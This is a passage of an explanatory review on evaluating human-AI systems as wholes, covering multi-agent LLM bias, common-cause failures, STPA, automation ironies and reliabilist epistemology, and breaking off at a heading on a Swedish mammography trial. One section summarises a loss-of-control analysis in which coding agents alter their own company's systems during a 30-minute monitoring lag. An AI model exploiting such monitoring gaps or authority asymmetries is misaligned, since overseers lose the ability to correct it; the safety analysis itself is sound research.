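The researchers traced the bias to how each agent responded to its experience. Across the likely memories, Llama 3.1 chose M 48.7 percent of the time in its second round and 56.3 percent in its third. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, next chose M 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Repeated rounds magnified the difference because agents met the favoured letter, and succeeded with it, more often.

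Flint Ashery and colleagues write that the collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents", but their own measurements show that a tester can deduce it from an isolated agent that has been given a memory. The bias is therefore emergent only in the modest sense that it cannot be deduced by testing an isolated agent with an empty memory.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) objects that the models may have recognised the game from research papers in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models they questioned thought they were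 playing against one partner, and that knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter should win. The objection is a good reason not to treat the groups as a model of human society. It matters less when assessing a system of agents, because the group's preference affects the result wherever it came from.

Later experiments found that the effect varies with the model and the choice it faces. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), GPT groups showed only mild collective bias, while Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time. Some groups agreed on the word their members had initially disliked. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) biased agents towards one of two answers. Groups aligned sharply when the bias was strong enough and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was low.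 An operator could therefore change a group's bias without replacing the model.

Most of these findings come from choices between arbitrary words or letters, where no answer is wrong. Agents that screen job applicants would have evidence to discuss, which could weaken or strengthen a collective preference.

### Feedback between people and models

Bias can also grow when people's answers train a model and the model's answers then influence people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports experiments on this by Glickman and Sharot with 1,401 people. In one task, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and leaned slightly towards sad. A model trained on their answers leaned further towards sad, and people who then saw the model's answers became more likely to judge faces as sad.

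Bias grew significantly more in these exchanges with AI than in exchanges between people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to models' tendency to amplify bias and partly to how people perceive AI. Accurate AI improved people's judgements, so the harm came from biased advice rather than from using AI.

Training can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose people call an ambiguous face sad 55 times out of 100. A model that has to match their answers as often as possible, with no other information, should call every such face sad, which would match 55 percent of the answers. A model that called faces sad at random 55 percent of the time would reproduce people's original bias but match only 50.5 percent. A developer who tested both models against people's answers would therefore choose the one with the much larger bias.

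Training a more capable model on the same answers would not solve this problem, because the answers contain the bias. The developer would need labels from another source, such as what the people in the photographs said they felt. Public agencies face a similar problem if they retrain a risk score on decisions that staff made while looking at the old one. For example, a child-welfare score that predicts foster placements could learn from placements that followed investigations prompted by its own earlier warnings. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that in such cases checking each component cannot replace checking the system, and that information about the consequences has to reach someone who can act on it.

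## How do engineers and organisation researchers assess whole systems?

Engineers often calculate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If the parts are in series, all of them have to work. Suppose a model reads a form correctly 99 percent of the time, a clerk enters the result correctly 98 percent of the time and a supervisor files it correctly 97 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the whole process succeeds 94.1 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97), less often than its weakest part. If the parts are in parallel, one working part is enough. Two smoke detectors that each miss 1 fire in 100 would both miss the same fire only once in 10,000, if their errors are independent.

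Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list four conditions for combining separate results in this way. Human-AI systems can break all of them:

| Condition | How human-AI systems break it |
|---|---|
| Components work independently | Language models often choose the same wrong answer |
| Components behave the same alone and together | Physicians give up correct answers after seeing a model's wrong one |
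| There are no feedback loops | People's judgements train a model, which then changes people's judgements |
| Interactions can be studied in pairs | Three models can all fail together more often than the pairwise figures suggest |

### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers have a standard correction for components that are not independent. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several components at about the same time, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. In the simplest model, β is the share of each component's failures that come from a shared cause. If two channels each fail with probability p, both fail with probability:

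βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1 percent | About once in 91,000 |
| 10 percent | About once in 10,000 |

A shared cause behind a tenth of the failures therefore makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if the channels failed independently. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make the pair only ten times as reliable, whereas a pair of independent channels would become 100 times as reliable.

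The channels' separate failure rates are not enough to calculate β, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates such figures from a database of equipment failures at nuclear plants. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments of commercial plants now mostly use more detailed models with several parameters. Software needs a different approach, because it does not wear out and identical copies contain identical mistakes. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the simpler β model to software in digital control systems.

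### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

To avoid identical mistakes, engineers can use N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the majority of the programs decide. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

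Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened in only about 126 tests if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together. One pair, written at different universities, failed together 325 times instead of the expected two.

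The students had been told not to discuss the project, yet some made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not think the written instructions had caused the shared mistakes.

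Redundancy still helped. The average program failed about 700 of the million tests. Based on the published counts, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with about one if failures were independent. A majority vote would therefore have been much more reliable than one program, but far less reliable than the usual assumption of independence predicts. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other software, since they tested one problem and fairly short programs.

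Language models have made programs easy to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with multiple versions of the same program. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so someone would need to measure how often their programs fail on the same inputs.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Even with perfect knowledge of failure rates, engineers would fail to anticipate some accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because components that each work as specified can combine dangerously. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. Extending the spacecraft's landing legs produced a brief signal that looked like touchdown. The software responded as specified by shutting down the engines, about 40 metres above the surface. The legs had also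 worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

Leveson separates safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that something meets its stated requirements, while safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing poison into the air. A machine that often breaks down can be safe if it always stops in a harmless state.

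Her method for finding dangerous interactions is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a problem of control, where people or machines act on a process and use feedback to decide what to do next. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied it to a clinician who uses AI to diagnose a patient:

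1. *Define losses and hazards.* A loss is an outcome to prevent, such as harm to the patient. A hazard is a condition that can lead to one, such as a clinician relying too heavily on the AI.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The clinician runs the AI, can ask for clarification, checks the diagnosis and makes the final decision. The AI provides a diagnosis and an explanation.
3. *Look for unsafe control actions.* An action can cause harm if someone omits it, performs it wrongly, performs it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or continues too long. The clinician might skip the check, check the wrong part of an image, check after treatment has begun, or stop after reading a summary.
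4. *Work out how each could happen.* The AI's explanation might be technically correct but fail to match how the clinician thinks about the disease, so the clinician misreads it. Analysts then write requirements to prevent this.

Hagiwara and colleagues used STPA to identify 12 unsafe control actions and 22 ways they could arise. They designed an interface that warns the clinician when different methods of explaining the AI's diagnosis disagree. In a test on 40 images of moles, two methods of highlighting the important parts of an image had an average overlap of only 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers treat 0.4 or less as a warning sign, so most images would trigger a warning, and clinicians might learn to ignore it. STPA identified a plausible danger but cannot show that the interface would reduce it, and no clinician has yet tested the interface.

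Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every accident scenario the older methods found, and many more. But Leveson developed the method, and a longer list of scenarios does not show how many accidents STPA would prevent.

### What hazard analysis finds in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to an alarm for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators. They found that the sepsis alarm supplies information if doctors are free to ignore it, but effectively controls their decisions if the hospital requires them to act on it. An accuracy test would give the same result in either case, although a false alarm would be more dangerous where doctors have to act on it. They also added a type of scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which an update or a new use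 changes what the AI can do before anyone adjusts the safeguards.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents from real developers to create an imaginary AI company whose agents write code for its own systems. The documents named someone who could expand an agent's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. Monitoring could also take 30 minutes, during which an agent might make many changes, so even a monitor that correctly detected a harmful change could react too late.

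These problems concern authority and timing, so testing the model alone would not reveal them. But companies may have unpublished controls, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

STPA also takes a lot of expert work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to help with the analysis. The researchers applied STPA to the tool itself, including its voting system and the engineer who supervises it.

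### People as components

Analysts use human reliability analysis to try to include people in the same calculations as machines. They divide a job into steps, give each step an error probability and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure. Suppose an operator misreads a display once in 100 readings, and time pressure raises this fivefold, to once in 20. If a colleague checks the readings independently and misses 1 in 10 of these errors, 1 reading in 200 will still be wrong. If the colleague has seen the operator's answer and misses half of the errors, 1 reading in 40 will be wrong.

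Leveson and Thomas object that human errors are not random events with fixed probabilities. They describe pilots who kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator but did not break the same pedals in real aircraft. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots pressed harder and for longer. An error rate measured in the simulator would not have applied to the same pilots in real aircraft. The same problem arises with AI. For example, a faulty AI led Vicente and Matute's volunteers into errors they rarely made alone.

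Automation can also make people worse at the task it leaves them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered operators who watch an automated industrial plant and take over if something goes wrong. Their skills decline because they rarely control the plant themselves, yet the unusual situations in which they must take over demand more skill than normal. They also need time to understand the situation; operators of manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to do this.

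Watching for rare problems is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making them write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. The operator must also judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator does.

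Bainbridge suggests regular practice at manual control or on a simulator. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make those decisions by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the argument to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

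### How a cockpit remembers

A good procedure can make people and equipment more dependable than a person's memory. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studied the cockpit as one system, an approach called distributed cognition. As an airliner slows to land, the pilots must change the shape of its wings at the right speeds, which depend on the plane's weight. If the plane flies too slowly for its wing shape, it may lose lift and fall.

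On the MD-80, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum speed of 227 knots until the wings change shape and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully extended. The pilot slides markers around the edge of both airspeed indicators to these and other speeds. Before landing, both pilots compare their markers with each other's and with the card.

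These checks catch different errors. If a marker slips, comparing the two indicators will reveal it. If someone opens the booklet to the wrong card, both sets of markers will be wrong in the same way and will still agree, but either pilot can catch the error by comparing the weight shown on the card with the weight display just above. Hutchins observed more than 100 flights, but he gives a simplified account of the procedure and does not report a measured error rate.

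The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco on July 6, 2013 shows that a cockpit can display the right target speed while neither the pilots nor the automation maintains it. The crew had set a target of 137 knots. On the approach, the captain selected an autopilot mode that started to add power, then switched off the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to hold the chosen speed, into a mode where it did not move the throttles. The captain expected it to maintain the speed, but the Boeing 777 slowed to about 103 knots, sank too low and hit the sea wall before the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

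In its accident report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found no mechanical failure that explained the crash. It attributed the crash mainly to the crew's handling of the descent and failure to monitor the speed. It also blamed the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained well enough. In an introduction to STPA, Thomas (2020) uses a control loop to analyse an accident with the same sequence of events. In this loop, the pilot's actions depend on what the pilot believes the aircraft is doing. The autothrottle would have passed a test of whether it worked as designed. The danger came from the difference between what it was designed to do and what the pilot believed it was doing, which only a test of the pilot and autothrottle together could reveal.

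### Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways that operators do not foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning a change in one part spreads rapidly to others. Extra safety devices can add to the complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

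Other researchers pointed to organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high reliability organisations and credited their success to making safety a shared priority, building a culture of reliability, learning from mistakes, and having backup people and equipment.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson criticise both positions in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011). They argue that the successful organisations do not refute Perrow, because those organisations are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a controller's mistake. They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he treated backups as the only way to make systems safer. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links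 between its parts. They can also limit harm without predicting its cause, for example by providing lifeboats.

Their critique suggests that an organisation should examine how much time its links leave for correcting errors. If an AI agent can make payments immediately, an error costs money before anyone sees it. If each payment waits a day, and staff check it and can cancel it, the same agent does less harm at the same error rate.

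### Which methods work for language models?

A pump's design can stay the same for years, so engineers can collect failure records from many similar pumps. A company may replace its language model several times a year, and records from the old model may not apply to the new one. A software failure rate also applies only to a particular mix of inputs. Users can ask a language model almost anything, and the mix changes as they find new things to ask. Sometimes nobody has defined what counts as a failure. Leveson points out that nothing can count as one without stated or assumed requirements, and few people could write complete requirements for a request such as "help me plan my week".

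Very low error rates are hard to establish even for a fixed system. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases takes about 3 million. An updated model may need new tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the rates that life-critical software needs. They add that engineers cannot avoid the problem by assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Carlucci and colleagues reject numerical estimates of the risk that a company loses control of its AI, because there is no agreed way to break the risk into steps and no past catastrophe has provided data.

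Reliability arithmetic still works for narrow, frequent tasks, such as reading dates from invoices. A company can run a fixed model and a human checker on the same invoices and count how often both fail, so it doesn't have to assume their errors are independent. It has to repeat the count when the model changes. Human reliability analysis transfers less well to human-AI systems, because a reviewer's error rate depends on the model as well as the person.

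STPA and Hutchins-style observation don't require failure rates, so they work better for models that keep changing. They can show who is able to stop an agent, or whether two checks rely on the same information. A hospital can't use them to estimate how many patients a remaining hazard will harm, and analysts have to revisit their findings when the model or its use changes. Bainbridge's argument becomes more relevant as models improve, because a reviewer who sees one error in 1,000 answers gets far less practice at recognising errors than one who sees one in 20.

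## Does reliability belong to the person, the model or the whole process?

Engineers have to decide what is part of a system before they can analyse it. A hospital's analysts might include only the doctor and the AI, or also the company that updates the AI. Philosophers face a similar choice when they ask whether someone is justified in believing what they learned from a machine. They largely agree that the machine's accuracy matters, but disagree about whether the machine is part of the process that produced the belief, and whether a group or system can itself know something or be responsible for a mistake.

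Much of the debate starts from process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains that, on this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight in daylight meets this standard, unlike wishful thinking. The believer does not need to know why the process works. Palermos (2020), in *Epistemic Collaborations*, notes that this avoids a problem for theories that require such knowledge, because most people cannot explain why their own memory or eyesight is reliable.

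### Where does the process end?

Suppose someone who has been indoors all day wants to know the temperature outside. A friend who has just come in could tell them that it is about 35°C, or they could read the same figure on a thermometer outside the window. Michaelian (2014), in *JFGI*, a paper named after internet slang for telling someone to look up the answer online, uses these cases to compare theories about where the process ends:

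| Theory | Is the friend part of the process? | Is the thermometer part of the process? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional reliabilism | No | No |
| Goldberg's extended reliabilism | Yes | No |
| Michaelian's distributed reliabilism | Yes | Yes |

In the traditional theory, the friend and the thermometer are background conditions, like good light for someone reading. They affect how often the person is right, but the process takes place entirely in the person's mind.

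The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues for including the friend by analogy with memory. Suppose someone remembers that a shop closes at six. If they originally guessed the time, remembering the guess perfectly does not justify the belief, so the process includes how they first formed the belief as well as how they stored and recalled it. In Goldberg's view, relying on another person is similar, except that the earlier part of the process took place in someone else's mind. If the friend guessed the temperature, the listener's belief is unjustified, however trustworthy the friend seemed.

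Goldberg leaves out instruments because the process needs a limit, or it would include everything that ever contributed to the belief. Goldberg sets the limit at people, who can be rational or irrational, careful or careless, unlike a thermometer. Michaelian replies that people also evaluate instruments, for reliability, and that the limit should depend on what happens in the process, not on whom people are willing to criticise. One option is to include whatever processes information and exclude whatever only carries it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, while a device that calculates the age processes information. By that test, an AI model that diagnoses a scan is part of the process.

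Goldberg's limit is harder to apply to chatbots, because their answers resemble what a person might say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, some philosophers deny that AI output is testimony, because they think testimony needs a speaker who is responsible for it. Others accept AI testimony and want to extend theories of testimony to cover it.

Michaelian mainly argues that if we include the friend, we should also include the thermometer. Michaelian keeps the focus on the person's belief and declines to argue that the person and the thermometer together know the temperature.

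Whether a belief counts as justified can depend on what we include in the process that produced it. Suppose a broken thermometer shows random temperatures, but a hidden helper heats or cools the room to match. Anyone who trusts the thermometer is always right, so traditional reliabilism counts their beliefs as justified. Michaelian argues that including the thermometer makes the process unreliable, which fits the intuition that something is wrong. But if the process also includes the helper, it always gives the right temperature. A child-welfare score could become accurate in the same way if officials removed children from their homes because it predicted foster care, whether or not the children were in danger.

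### When the group itself is reliable

Palermos goes further than Michaelian and argues that a group can itself be reliable and responsible. In one example, friends ask a married couple where they bought a stuffed goose. The husband remembers that they were in British Columbia. The wife recalls a lake and two towns near it, the husband mentions fruit stands, and the wife then remembers the name, Peachland. Perhaps neither would have remembered it alone.

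Palermos's argument depends on how people influence each other. He defines a property as a regular pattern in how something behaves. When people continuously respond to one another, they can produce patterns that none of them would produce alone and that are not the sum of their separate contributions. Palermos concludes that such a pattern must belong to the group. The total weight of five people is not a group property in this sense, because it is only a sum. A research team's reliability can be one, because members adjust how they work together over time and catch one another's mistakes.

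This does not always make a group reliable. Palermos acknowledges that a group with enough money could keep failing without changing its methods. Members can also persuade one another instead of correcting mistakes, as when teams of large language models reached almost complete agreement but corrected very few errors.

Palermos writes mainly about people, but would count a device as part of a group if it and the other members continuously influenced each other. A radiologist who sees a fixed alert would probably not form a group with the AI, because the alert does not respond to the radiologist. Someone who works through a problem with a chatbot comes closer to forming one, because each responds to the other. But an evaluator may need to test people and AI together in both cases, since even a fixed alert can change a radiologist's diagnosis.

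### Judging institutions by how often they reach the truth

An evaluator can also compare ways of organising people without deciding whether a group knows anything. *Systems-oriented social epistemology* (Goldman, 2007) proposes judging institutions by how well they promote truth and avoid error. For example, an evaluator could compare courts where opposing sides present their cases with courts where the judge leads the investigation.

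The rule for combining opinions can matter as much as who holds them. In *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, Goldman (2004) imagines a weather bureau with five forecasters who independently predict whether it will rain. Two are right 90 percent of the time and three 60 percent.

| How the bureau decides | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87.7% |
| Follow one of the two best forecasters | 90.0% |
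| Give the best forecasters more weight | 92.7% |

With the best weights, the bureau follows the two best forecasters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree. The two best are both right 81 percent of the time and disagree 18 percent of the time. The majority of the other three is right 64.8 percent of the time, so the bureau's accuracy is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 ≈ 0.927. Each forecaster's skill is the same in every row, so testing the forecasters separately would not show which rule the bureau uses.

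Goldman's real-world example is the FBI before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Agents in different places knew that certain suspects were taking flight lessons, but the officials in Washington who could have acted did not combine the reports. Goldman finds no clear evidence that any individual was irrational. The failure was in how the FBI shared and combined its information. Whether "the FBI" knew about the pattern depends on whether the name refers to all its agents or only to the officials in charge.

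### Good reasoners in a bad group

A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Goldman describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is legally liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
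| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the law. A panel of AI models that voted on each question separately could do the same.

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, defend the more general claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and irrational individuals rational ones. In their mathematical model, scientists repeatedly choose what to try and share their results with colleagues. A method succeeds if the chance of choosing the best option approaches 100 percent over time. Two doctors who are comparing treatments A and B can show how the results arise:

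- *A method that works alone can fail in a group.* Suppose a doctor usually gives the treatment with the best record so far, but gives the nth patient a random treatment with probability 1/n. The expected number of random trials is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, so the doctor eventually learns which treatment is better. Now suppose the doctor experiments less when a colleague supplies more evidence. With twice as many results to learn from, the probability falls to 1/n². The expected number of random trials is now 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. If both doctors do this, they may settle permanently on the worse treatment.
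- *Methods that fail alone can work in a group.* Suppose each doctor gives a favourite treatment to the nth patient with probability 1/n, and otherwise gives the treatment with the best record. A doctor who favours A and works alone may have early success with it and never try B. But if a colleague favours B, both treatments keep getting trials, and both doctors learn which is better.

The second group succeeds because its members do not all neglect the same option. An erratic juror can help a jury for a similar reason.

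Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that if each scientist's method finds the best option whatever their colleagues do, the group will find it too. Testing individual components could therefore establish that a whole system works, but only if each component were tested in every system where it might operate, not just alone.

These proofs cover the very long run and do not show how many patients would get the worse treatment first. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that individual and group rationality can diverge in theory, but are sceptical about supposed real cases of rational groups with irrational members. The doctor's preference for a favourite treatment, for instance, may be irrational only by the standards of someone who works alone, and could be sensible when a colleague tests the alternative.

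### Synergy as one piece of evidence

Ferrario and colleagues apply reliabilism to people who work with AI, drawing on research into distributed cognition such as Hutchins's study of the cockpit. They take the perspective of someone who receives the joint answer, such as a patient whose doctor used AI. In their theory, the patient is justified in believing the diagnosis if and only if a reliable human-AI process produced it. The patient cannot observe reliability directly and must rely on evidence, such as past synergy, where the doctor and AI did better together than either did alone.

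Ferrario and colleagues give four objections to making synergy the only standard:

1. It has little theory behind it. Researchers define it by comparing scores, but lack a good account of how people and AI combine their answers to achieve it.
2. Nobody can measure it at the moment of decision, because the correct answer is still unknown. Synergy in past cases may also disappear when the AI changes or users develop new habits.
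3. It measures only relative accuracy, so it can hide a high error rate or worse results for one group of patients.
4. It ignores how large the gain is and what it costs.

To address the last objection, they subtract the cost from the gain:

net gain = Δ − λc

Here Δ is how much the error falls compared with the better partner alone, and c is the extra resources, such as time, that working together takes. The institution chooses λ, the smallest improvement it will accept for each unit of c. Suppose the better partner alone is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the two together in 8 percent, so Δ is 2 percentage points. If a hospital requires 1 point for every extra minute per case, the net gain is 1 point when working together takes one extra minute and −1 point when it takes three. A hospital with more staff might set λ low enough that the three-minute case also gives a positive net gain.

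A process can also be reliable without synergy. If an AI never made mistakes, a doctor who always accepted its answers would be perfectly reliable but could not improve on them. In another of Ferrario and colleagues' examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-comparison tool usually agree, so combining them adds little accuracy. Their results can still be highly reliable because the laboratory accepts only suitable recordings, tests its staff and has colleagues review the work.

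Conversely, an unreliable AI can be part of a fairly reliable process. Ferrario and colleagues describe a student, Jack, who uses a free chatbot for mathematics but checks its steps against textbooks and tries unusual cases. He often catches the chatbot's mistakes, and it sometimes prompts him to correct his own. A classmate therefore has some reason to trust their joint answers, even though nobody has properly tested the chatbot on mathematics.

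Other evidence includes whether the AI predicts the right thing, whether anyone has tested the process under the conditions of use, and how the organisation trains staff and handles updates. Ferrario and colleagues turn these into a reporting checklist, but they give no formula for combining the items, because each item's importance depends on the setting. Two evaluators could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a process is reliable enough.

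### Which process should the evaluator measure?

Only a type of process has a success rate, and every diagnosis belongs to many types. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of someone who believes they are looking at a computer. The belief comes from vision, from vision under favourable conditions, and from vision under favourable conditions at that exact place and time. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that a complete reliabilist theory has to identify clearly which processes it means. With some invented success rates, the problem for a diagnosis made with AI looks like this:

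| Type of process | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Any doctor at the hospital with any version of the AI | 90% |
| Any doctor at the hospital with the current version | 93% |
| This doctor with the current version | 84% |
| This doctor with the current version and a blurred scan | 70% |
| This diagnosis alone | 0% or 100% |

If justification requires a process that is right at least 85 percent of the time, the patient's belief is justified in the first two rows but not the next two.

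Ferrario and colleagues would choose something like the second row, because they keep the task, the AI and the procedure fixed and let the cases and the qualified users vary. They don't specify how much users can differ before an average becomes misleading, which matters because the radiologists in the embolism study differed widely in how often they followed the AI. They also treat stability after updates as evidence about the process, although an update changes the AI that their definition keeps fixed.

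Lyons suggests in *Algorithm and Parameters* that two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same detailed mental procedure produced them, with the same values for any psychological variables that affect it. An evaluator could extend this to AI by recording the model's version and settings, but nobody can yet describe a doctor's reasoning in the same detail.

Narrow types also contain few cases. If a doctor was right in 8 of 10 similar cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. With 800 correct out of 1,000, it runs from 77 to 82 percent. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between a precise rate for a broad type and a very uncertain rate for the type the patient cares about.

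Testing the model alone does not avoid the problem, because its score also depends on the version, the wording of the questions and the kind of case. Joint tests just have more conditions to specify. In practice, the evaluator can choose the type of process that suits the decision. A hospital buying an AI needs the rate for all its doctors, while a patient would rather know the rate for their own doctor. Choosing this way does not solve the philosophical problem, because the same diagnosis could then be justified for the hospital and unjustified for the patient.

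### Does the person deserve credit for the answer?

Philosophers called virtue reliabilists argue that a reliable process is not enough for knowledge, because the true belief must also come from the believer's ability. In one of their examples, a brain lesion causes a man named Alvin to form true beliefs about arithmetic. Alvin does not understand why this happens, so he does not seem to know the answers, however reliable the lesion is. Someone who copies a chatbot's correct answers without understanding them may seem to be in a similar position.

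Michaelian replies that the person's own contribution varies too much to serve as a test. A driver who combines maps, satellite navigation and advice from passengers contributes far more than a tourist who asks the first passer-by for directions. The tourist contributes very little, since people are barely better than chance at detecting lies, yet seems to know the way after getting correct directions. Since nobody can say how large a contribution must be, Michaelian prefers to judge beliefs by the reliability of the process.

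Michaelian admits that this does not explain why Alvin seems to lack knowledge. Reliabilism also has no clear point at which a process becomes reliable enough for knowledge. Michaelian tentatively suggests that we stop looking for one and treat true beliefs as more or less reliably produced. Palermos instead keeps the ability requirement and credits the group. Michaelian resists treating a system that includes machines as an agent, because the people in it are already agents and the theory does not need another.

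Ability also matters for a practical reason. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable AI answers could discourage people from understanding the reasons behind them. A hospital's diagnoses might remain accurate while its doctors gradually lost the ability to explain or check them. An evaluator could detect some of this loss by testing the doctors without AI or with a faulty AI system, but those tests would show only whether the doctors could still reach the right answer, not whether they understood it. Reliabilists and their critics still disagree about whether understanding matters if the answers are equally accurate without it.

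### Who is responsible for the errors?

If an error comes from the whole system, everyone involved may blame someone else. Palermos quotes Michaelian and Arango-Muñoz, who see no clear sense in which a joint memory system like the married couple's could be responsible for its failures. The philosopher Ronald Giere avoids the issue by allowing knowledge without a knower, so that people can say science has established a fact without naming any person or group that knows it.

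Palermos argues that a group forms beliefs responsibly if its members monitor one another well enough to notice problems. Such a group may accept a result if nobody objects. But people may also not object because they have stopped checking, which is one possible reason radiologists in the embolism study rejected fewer of the AI's alerts over time. Palermos's account concerns responsibility for beliefs, so it does not settle who should compensate an injured patient.

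An organisation can measure the reliability of the whole process without blaming everyone equally, because it can decide in advance who is responsible for what. Ferrario and colleagues treat clear accountability and incentives for staff to think critically as part of the evidence that a process is reliable. Goldman points out that when a corporation faces criminal charges, courts usually consider what the officers in control of the act, for example the chief financial officer rather than the chief executive, knew or intended. A hospital could make one manager responsible for the AI's alert settings and another for approving updates, while the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis.

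Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone acted reasonably. The two doctors who settled on the worse treatment each had a sensible reason to experiment less, because they could learn from each other's results. A hospital could make someone responsible for checking whether the doctors together were still testing both treatments. But if the hospital assigned no one because nobody foresaw the problem, none of these theories determines who, if anyone, was at fault.

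## When should evaluators test the whole system, and how?

Testing a whole human-AI system is slow and expensive, so it makes most sense where people can overrule the AI, or the AI can influence them, and where mistakes do serious harm. Breast cancer screening meets both conditions. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their scans read under one of two complete procedures, one with AI and one without. They followed the women for two years to see which cancers each procedure had missed.

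### How the Swedish trial worked

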